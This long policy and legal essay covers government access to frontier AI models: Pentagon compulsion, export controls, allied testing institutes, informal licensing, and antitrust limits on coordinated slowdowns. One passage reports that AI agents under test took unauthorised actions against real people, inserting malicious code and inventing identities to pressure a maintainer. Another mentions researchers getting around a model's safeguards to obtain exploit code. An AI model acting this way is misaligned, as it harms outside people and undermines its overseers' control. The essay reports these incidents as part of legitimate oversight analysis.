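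The government could probably order a developer that already sells a model to serve the Pentagon first, and order a developer that is withholding a model to report on it. Its power to make other demands is more doubtful, partly because the Commerce Department's regulations let suppliers reject some priority orders unless the department directs otherwise.

- **Dropping usage limits.** A supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two prohibitions were such terms. The government could reply that the rule is about commercial matters such as price, and does not let a seller control what an army does with its purchase.
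- **Retraining a model.** A supplier may also reject an order for something it does not supply. A version trained to do what every existing version refuses is arguably a new product, and forcing a company to create it might raise a free-speech claim. This defence would have helped Anthropic less than it seems, because its limits were contractual. The Pentagon mainly needed a clause deleted.
- **Handing over a withheld model.** A supplier may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in two years. A model that has never left the company fits that description well. One that 50 outside organisations already use fits it much less well, so giving defenders early access could weaken a developer's grounds for refusing the military.

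Hegseth did not carry out his threat, and the Anthropic rulings did not settle these questions. Lin pointed out that the threat contradicted the designation, since using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

In the army example, a compulsory order would add little if the army already held a static copy of the model. It would matter if the model ran on the developer's computers and the developer wanted to stop the service. The government could argue that the company was able to continue because it had been providing the service until then. The Act would protect the company from damages claims for obeying the order, but the soldiers would still be using a faulty model.

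### Elected officials or vendors?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither soldiers nor citizens choose the head of an AI company. A supplier's limits can also cause delays in an emergency. Michael claimed that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. If that is accurate, officers might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack.

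Thayer (2026) puts the government's case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor becoming critical to a mission while keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer argues that commanders cannot plan operations that depend on a tool that may not be available.

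Amodei replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company saw its limits as a description of what Claude could safely do, not as an attempt to direct military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

The reply works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mostly about reliability and its engineers had relevant knowledge. It works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more than a user intended, but it mainly objected that the law was out of date, and a company has no special authority to decide that. Still, a seller can normally decline a sale for moral reasons, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Those alternatives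 weaken the case for compulsion, but they also mean one company's refusal may do little to prevent the use it objects to.

The government's argument also equates the executive with democratic government as a whole. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department that wants to use the model is the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on accountable commanders but doubts that people will trust this administration to respect the checks that approach depends on. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

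Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits by law, including a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Such surveillance is already illegal, so the ban would clarify little unless Congress also defined which AI-assisted searches count as unlawful. A law with that definition would bind every supplier, so a competitor could not win the contract by dropping the limit.

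## Which allied governments get access, and who decides?

Limits set by Congress would govern how American agencies use a model. The White House, the Commerce Department and the developers have so far decided whether a foreign government gets access to one, and their decisions have changed at short notice.

### The June export directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. That wording makes no exception for allies, so it covered British government testers too.

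Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Washington Examiner reported a different trigger, suspected Chinese access. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic complained that the letter did not give details of the security concern.

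The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. HSF Kramer likens the directive to the "is informed" letters the department uses to impose a licence requirement on one company for a particular product. Nvidia had received such letters about sales to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

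These rules probably do not cover a model that stays on American servers. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis which points out that when a foreigner types a question into such a model, the software never leaves the country. The government could reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. That would be a reason to block those answers, but hardly every use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority". Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

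The government had reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had Mythos's hacking ability, and a full technical review might have given attackers weeks to use it. But the evidence of danger was weak. In its own tests, Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration attack. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Nationality was a poor filter in any case, because the order shut out allied defenders while leaving American criminals free to use the same technique.

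The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access to Mythos 5.

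The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its announcement, the company promised to give designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government testing. The US government ended up with more privileged access than it had before the directive, while some allied users still had none.

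The decision process was also irregular. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, and that the department acted before those tests could have begun. A developer could therefore follow the order's voluntary process and Commerce could still cut off its foreign customers.

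### Britain's access, and how it lapsed

Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) is a directorate of the country's science and technology department. It has regularly tested American models before release, and by late July 2026 it was testing Mythos 5 with the developer's cyber filters switched off.

The AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill because it cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It has agreements with some developers, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but such memorandums normally create no legally enforceable duty. The institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

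The weakness of this position became obvious in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The request came to light two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the request as the institute's second setback that month.

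Letting American agencies go first gives them a head start on repairs and limits the number of places from which a model could leak. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), two British pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. Withholding a model from Britain also hinders that work.

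The White House reversed itself after 17 days, and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without objection from the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

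### Germany, the European Commission and other allies

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an AI security institute, four days before Lutnick's letter. The institute began as a small "nucleus" inside two agencies, the cybersecurity authority BSI and the network regulator BNetzA, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its mandate as scientific and non-regulatory, and its permanent legal form as still undecided.

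The German institute has the same problem as Britain's, and its host agencies create another. One of them, BNetzA, helps enforce the EU's AI Act in Germany, so a developer might fear that a model shared for research would become evidence in an enforcement case. The Institute for Law & AI, in an earlier version of the same report, suggests that the German institute should give the two regulators only general findings, with nothing confidential about a particular developer. Until Germany has its own access, it depends on what partner institutes abroad choose to share. It has a cooperation agreement with INESIA, the institute's French counterpart, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*, but the agreement can't provide access to an American model that neither institute has.

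The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act to demand information about a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, as RUSI explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

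These powers are much less useful for a model that a developer is withholding. The Act exempts research and development before release, so the Commission probably cannot demand a model that exists only on the developer's own computers and has never reached the European market. Regulatory power may also make voluntary early access harder to get. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain's institute, which cannot impose penalties, has had pre-release access to models that the Commission might have to wait for.

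*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. There is little public evidence that any of them regularly receives unreleased American models. Some allied bodies have instead had access as defenders. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined Glasswing in June, shortly before the export directive.

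| Body | What it can get | What access rests on | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, sometimes with filters off | Goodwill, set out in voluntary agreements | The developer, and in practice the White House |
| Germany's institute | No announced access to unreleased models | Goodwill, if a developer agrees | The developer, and in practice the White House |
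| European Commission | Information on, and evaluation of, models on the EU market | Law | EU legislators, though a developer can keep a model out of Europe |
| NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos for defensive work, according to press reports | Probably a contract with Anthropic | Anthropic, or the US government through export controls |
| Other national institutes | Little public evidence of unreleased models | Goodwill | The developer, and in practice the White House |

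### Can a developer give Britain a model first?

Executive Order 14409 does not expressly forbid developers from sharing a model with another government before release. It is unclear whether an allied government counts as one of the "other trusted partners" that get a model after the US review.

If it does, a participating developer would give Britain the model only after that review, and only if US officials had agreed to include Britain among the partners. But the order associates the term "trusted partner" with protecting critical infrastructure, so it may not cover allied testers. In that case, the order would not prevent the developer from giving Britain the model on the same day as the NSA, or earlier.

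The nondisclosure terms of the unpublished August framework may also stop a developer from discussing the US review with a foreign tester, or from giving that tester the model during the review. The official's September remark about "our policy" suggests a general rule that the US reviews models first. The October reversal may have changed that rule or only withdrawn one request. Nobody outside the process can tell which, and a developer that guessed wrong could face another export directive.

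A model could also reach an ally through the US government. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's advice to developers, recommends that they insist on legal and technical protection against "further dissemination" before they hand over a model. Without that protection, a developer might not know whether its model had gone beyond the agencies it dealt with, and so might be unable to say truthfully how many governments had a model it was withholding from the public.

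### Who controls a shared finding

Intelligence services commonly share secrets on the condition that the supplying service decides who else may see them. In the American system this is called originator control. A recipient that wants to publish the material or pass it to a third country must first ask. The rule also covers new documents that repeat or summarise the secret.

Suppose British testers want to warn the public that an unreleased model can disable a power grid. What they can publish depends on how they learned it:

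- If the developer gave them the model and they used their own test, they have no American secret to protect. Only their agreement with the developer and British secrecy law restrict them.
- If they used a classified test that the NSA had lent them, the score could reveal what the test measures. They would need American consent to publish it.
- If the NSA told them the result, they could not publish it or pass it to Germany without consent, even if they thought that the developer had broken its promise.

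In practice, findings would often combine shared information with a country's own work. A British team might learn of an American finding and then confirm it with its own test. The confirmation would be British work, but American officials could object that the team had known where to look. Even if Britain won that argument, it might decide not to publish, because the NSA could respond by sharing less in future.

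Originator control is well justified because intelligence services would share far fewer warnings if any recipient could release them, and a secret warning about a dangerous model is more useful to Britain than none. But it also means that a country can learn a great deal through classified channels and still be unable to correct a false public claim. For anyone relying on a developer's promise, an ally that can publish the results of an inferior test may be more useful than one that has the best test but must keep the results secret.

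### More users, or a second check?

On one view, allied access undermines the claim that a model is being withheld. Every institute that receives the model adds staff and computers through which it could leak, and the public seldom learns how many institutes have it. Testers also tend to use the least restricted version.

The best evidence for this view is an accident in July at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had access to the live internet and the developers' filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, which Anthropic was then restricting to a small group because of its hacking ability, was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure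 the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

The activity ran from 25 to 28 July before the security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked. The institute found that the activity caused no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute's error is also a reason to doubt that a government tester will automatically keep an unfiltered model safe.

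The opposing view is that allied testers provide a second check on a developer and on the US government. The same incident also supports this view, because the institute discovered the behaviour, told the affected people and published an account. In October the institute published further findings on why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and described changes to its own security. US officials, by contrast, had reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. If only American agencies had tested Mythos 5, outsiders might not have heard about such behaviour.

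A second tester adds more when it differs more from the first. If American and British testers each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they use the same methods, they may miss the same capabilities, leaving the figure near 30%. An institute that could test only after American review, with American tools and under American secrecy rules, would be closer to the second case.

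Testing by allied institutes is also a weaker check because the institutes depend on developers for access. Wählisch argues that an institute may soften its criticism for fear of losing access, and that it cannot make a company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. Rasser proposes that Congress create a security review agency, with a path towards "mutual recognition" between allies, so that access depends less on ad hoc permission. Recognition could save developers from repeating the same test in each country, but if allies simply accepted the American result, they would lose the second test that makes their access useful.

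The two views fit different kinds of ally. At the illustrative leak rate of one in a thousand per organisation per year, ten allied testing institutes would add about a 1% annual chance of at least one leak, and a hundred allied agencies would add nearly 10%. A testing institute that publishes its findings gives the public a check in return for that risk, but an allied army or intelligence service that uses the model secretly does not.

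Allies that were denied access would still get capable models before long. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An ally without access could build its defences on open models, as RUSI warns some countries may do, but it could not use them to check whether an American developer was keeping a promise about an unreleased model.

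## What law governs government access when the agreement is voluntary?

Britain's AI Security Institute could not successfully sue a developer that stopped sending it models. The US government's early access to models also depends largely on agreements that courts would struggle to enforce, although it has far more ways than the British government to pressure a developer. Several kinds of US law, including contract, administrative, free-speech and antitrust law, apply to parts of the arrangement, but none gives outsiders a reliable way to stop an agency from using a model that its developer has promised to withhold.

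### Who owes what to whom

Trump and the six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "I signed it as president," Trump said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But the Accord's four layers of controls place duties only on companies, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It is probably not a contract either. US courts look for an exchange of promises and an intention to be legally bound, and the phrase "morally binding" suggests that the signatories did not intend this. If Google dismissed its outside auditor, neither the White House nor OpenAI could sue under the Accord.

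A company's own pledge has no other party. When Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, it announced the pause publicly and kept the power to change it. No agency promised in return not to ask for the models.

The legal form of the CAISI testing agreements is only partly known. NIST described the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memorandums of understanding, which agencies normally use for cooperation that neither side can enforce. Public accounts do not establish whether the May 2026 agreements take the same form. They could instead be cooperative research and development agreements, the standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company, which can oblige the laboratory to keep the company's information confidential.

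The government accepts some obligations under the executive order's August framework, but the confidentiality and intellectual-property terms highlighted by the law firm Ropes & Gray mainly protect the developer. If officials leaked a model's design, the developer might have a constitutional claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets that a pesticide maker had submitted under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality. The framework has no statute behind it, so a similar claim would be less certain.

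A confidentiality claim would not help a rival developer that had paused its own work or a foreign government worried about espionage. An agency could keep the model secret, use it to break into foreign networks, and owe neither of them anything under the framework.

The legal position depends on who receives the model:

| Access class | Legal source of access | Version supplied | Permitted uses | Who could object or sue |
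|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, such as CAISI or the NSA | Testing agreement, or the framework under Executive Order 14409 | Often one with safeguards reduced or removed | Testing; the framework's limits on other uses are unpublished | The developer, if its agreement is a binding contract |
| Cyber defender | The developer's customer terms | One with some cyber safeguards lifted | Authorised security work | The developer can end access; the customer can sue under its contract |
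| Military user | A procurement or prototype contract | Sometimes a static copy on a classified network | All lawful uses, or those uses minus agreed limits | The developer, under the contract; Congress, through oversight and funding |
| Intelligence user | A contract, often classified, or possibly an evaluation that continues into use | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | The developer; inspectors general; congressional committees; a surveillance target with proof |
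| Allied tester | An agreement with the developer, usually unenforceable | Sometimes one with filters off | Testing | The developer can refuse; the White House can ask it to refuse; the ally has no right to insist |

The developer appears in every row of the last column, but it has a commercial interest in good relations with the government and may have agreed to the use. Members of the public who relied on the developer's promise have almost no standing in any of these relationships.

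### Is the framework licensing in practice?

Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Critics on the left and the right think the administration has created a licensing system anyway. *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

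The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same charge from the left. Its best evidence is that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, which Sam Altman announced as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days for permission, much as it would under a licensing law.

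Legal advice to companies also suggests why they might not feel free to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but they warn that a developer that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources and becoming a trusted partner. Reddy adds in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the benchmark is classified, a developer must engage with the government to learn whether its model is covered. Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could turn the framework into a de facto standard of care. After an accident, an injured party might then ask in court why the developer had skipped a review that all its main competitors accepted.

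A White House official said in July that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases. In August, David Sacks attacked proposals for an approval agency as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences in the United States. He argued that such an agency would hold models in long queues and handicap the country against China (Fortune, 2026). These statements are good evidence that the administration does not want a formal licensing agency, but weaker evidence about how companies experience its requests, since the release of GPT-5.6 was delayed.

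The June export controls on Anthropic did not legally contradict the order's disclaimer, although the Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. The disclaimer limits what section 3 of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate power under the 2018 export law. The center concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. But the distinction gives developers little protection, because the government can keep the review voluntary and still use export controls against a company that declines it.

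Both of the main examples also predate the August framework. They show that the executive branch can hold up a release or force a model off the market, but not that the framework requires permission. A better test would be what happens if a leading developer declines the review and releases a very capable model. Reddy thinks companies are unlikely to decline, given the government's treatment of Anthropic.

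On the available evidence, the arrangement has the effect of a licence for models that worry the White House, but without published standards or a right of appeal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a real licensing system for model releases would need a new act of Congress. They think courts would probably uphold one if it had adequate procedural safeguards. A government that gets similar results by request avoids both the vote in Congress and the safeguards.

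The secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would forbid it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

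### When does a request become coercion?

The First Amendment limits what officials can achieve by informal pressure. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission sent a wholesale distributor lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed titles. The distributor stopped selling them.

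Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed, observing that people do not lightly disregard an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The state had created a system of censorship without the hearings and judicial supervision that a lawful one would need. The Court also allowed the publishers to sue, even though the commission had written only to their distributor.

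In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had told Lloyd's executives she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power to punish or suppress its views. Four factors help separate persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

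The GPT-5.6 request gives a mixed result on these four points. The government had power, because two weeks earlier it had forced two Anthropic models offline. OpenAI had reason to see a threat, and Altman made clear that the company would have preferred an open launch. But OpenAI described it as a request, and the public record contains no threat of consequences. A court would want to see what officials wrote and said.

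OpenAI would also have to show that the pressure restricted speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to produce, but not its weights. They cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which judges treated an academic's encryption source code as protected speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts. The government would also argue that it was worried about hacking ability and was not trying to suppress anyone's views. Anthropic's successful claim against the Pentagon was easier in this respect, because Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

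The doctrine is even less useful against pressure to hand over a model. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concern officials who want somebody to stop speaking or to stop helping a speaker, and an agency that asks for early access is not preventing a release. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, fits such a demand better, but a company that consents normally gives up its Fourth Amendment objection. To keep that objection, the company would have to prove that its consent was not voluntary, even though the records would show months of cooperative meetings.

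### Why a court might never reach the question

A developer could challenge a request under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review federal agencies' actions, but generally only "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A phone call asking for a delay has no direct legal consequences. The NSA's decision that a model is "covered" might complete the agency's decision-making, but under the order the label does not by itself restrict the model's sale.

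The developer's best precedent for challenging a label in court would be *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), in which the Supreme Court let a company challenge an official finding that its land contained protected waters. The finding deprived the company of protection against government enforcement, even though it did not order the company to do anything. A label could become reviewable for a similar reason if agencies started to exclude uncovered or unreviewed models from contracts.

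Commerce's June directive to Anthropic was much more clearly final because it was an order. But Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, which is harder than arguing that it acted unreasonably. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech made this kind of argument in June, but the government soon lifted the controls, which leaves a court much less to decide.

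Anyone other than the developer would also need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Legion could point to a service it had lost. A rival that paused because it believed another company's promise would find it much harder to show an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". A rival that suspects an agency of using a withheld model has the same difficulty, because secrecy hides the evidence.

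Customers who sue the government over a delayed model would have to show that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such material. AI developers also have their own reasons for delaying dangerous models, and the government could cite a company's public safety pledge as evidence of them.

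Even a plaintiff with standing could be unable to obtain or use the evidence. The government can refuse freedom-of-information requests for classified documents and invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a trial.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors. A joint pause could solve that problem, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

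A safety rationale may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Agreeing to slow innovation can also be an antitrust offence. In 1969, US carmakers settled a government case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment.

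Antitrust law gives developers more freedom to agree on how to test a model than on when to release it. A shared test can make products better and lets each company set its own pace. An agreement not to start training before March limits what customers can buy, which is the harm the law exists to prevent. A company that slows down on its own takes little antitrust risk, so Anthropic could delay its own pretraining in November without anyone's permission.

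*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday in September. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, but they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

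The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. The companies can plausibly answer that competitors can respond to the same danger without agreeing on anything, and that talks about safety need not include a schedule. But Lehane's statement makes it harder to call their announcements a coincidence.

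The Accord does not protect its signatories from antitrust law. They agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and a president's approval of such meetings does not suspend the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that only the procedure Congress had laid down could give them immunity.

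Developers have therefore asked for an exemption, and the government has been hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about broad protection for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the developers want to keep out smaller competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

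The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began, but it applies mainly to broad exemptions. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable letter reassures them that the department is unlikely to sue, but consumers still can.

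### The shield in section 708

The Defense Production Act contains a procedure that would offer real protection. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims, civil or criminal, for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The procedure has several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it. The president can delegate the next steps only to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
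2. That official consults the Attorney General and the FTC's chair, and gets the Attorney General's approval, before inviting companies to negotiate.
3. The companies negotiate under published rules, with federal officials present and a full transcript.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for the national defence.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

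An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. A company that relies on the defence must prove that it followed the rules and the agreement's terms, and it cannot use the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Conversations held before the government started the process, such as those Lehane confirmed, would not qualify.

Section 708 is in force, and Congress exempted it from the expiry date that applies to most of the Defense Production Act. The government has used it for shipping and, during the pandemic in 2020, for an agreement among medical equipment suppliers. There is no public record of an AI slowdown agreement under it, and the *Buist* complaint states that the developers had no waiver of any kind.

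Those earlier agreements helped companies supply more of something the country needed, so using the act for an agreement to supply less would be new. The act's definition of national defence includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so an official could argue that a pause would prevent AI-driven attacks on power grids. The Attorney General could answer that an agreement on better testing would do the same with less harm to competition. An administration that describes the exemption request as an attempt by companies to protect themselves from competition seems unlikely to start the procedure.

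If a future administration did start the procedure, the government would be in a strong position to demand an exception for itself. Officials would start and attend the talks, and would have to certify that the resulting agreement served the national defence. A pause that also stopped work for the armed forces would be harder to certify than one that exempted that work. The transcript and the published finding would at least record the choice, although officials could keep classified parts secret.

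Other protections are narrower. Ropes & Gray notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but sharing details of a software flaw is very different from agreeing on a training schedule. A US defence also would not bind European regulators, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver.

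### What can enforce a public pledge?

The best-known tool is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has long used it against companies that break their published privacy policies. The agency considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A false claim that a model has certain safeguards would probably qualify. A false claim to have delayed training by six weeks is a harder case, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

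Only the FTC can enforce section 5. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys it. Ferguson's doubts about the developers' sincerity could make him more willing to expose a false pledge. But if a company had broken its pledge in order to help an American intelligence agency, the FTC would be suing over conduct that another part of the government wanted to keep secret.

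State consumer law can reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike over public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the statements were political debate, but California's Supreme Court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations, made to help sell its products, can count as commercial speech, so false-advertising law applied. Under that reasoning, a developer's announcement about its safety practices might be grounds for a lawsuit even though it does not describe a product. Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs in California have had to show that the deception cost them money or property.

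Under all these laws, a promise about the future is different from a false statement of fact, so a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has not lied. Because Anthropic openly replaced its commitment to stop training at certain danger thresholds, regulators had little to prosecute. A company that quietly abandons a pledge but continues to advertise it faces a greater legal risk.

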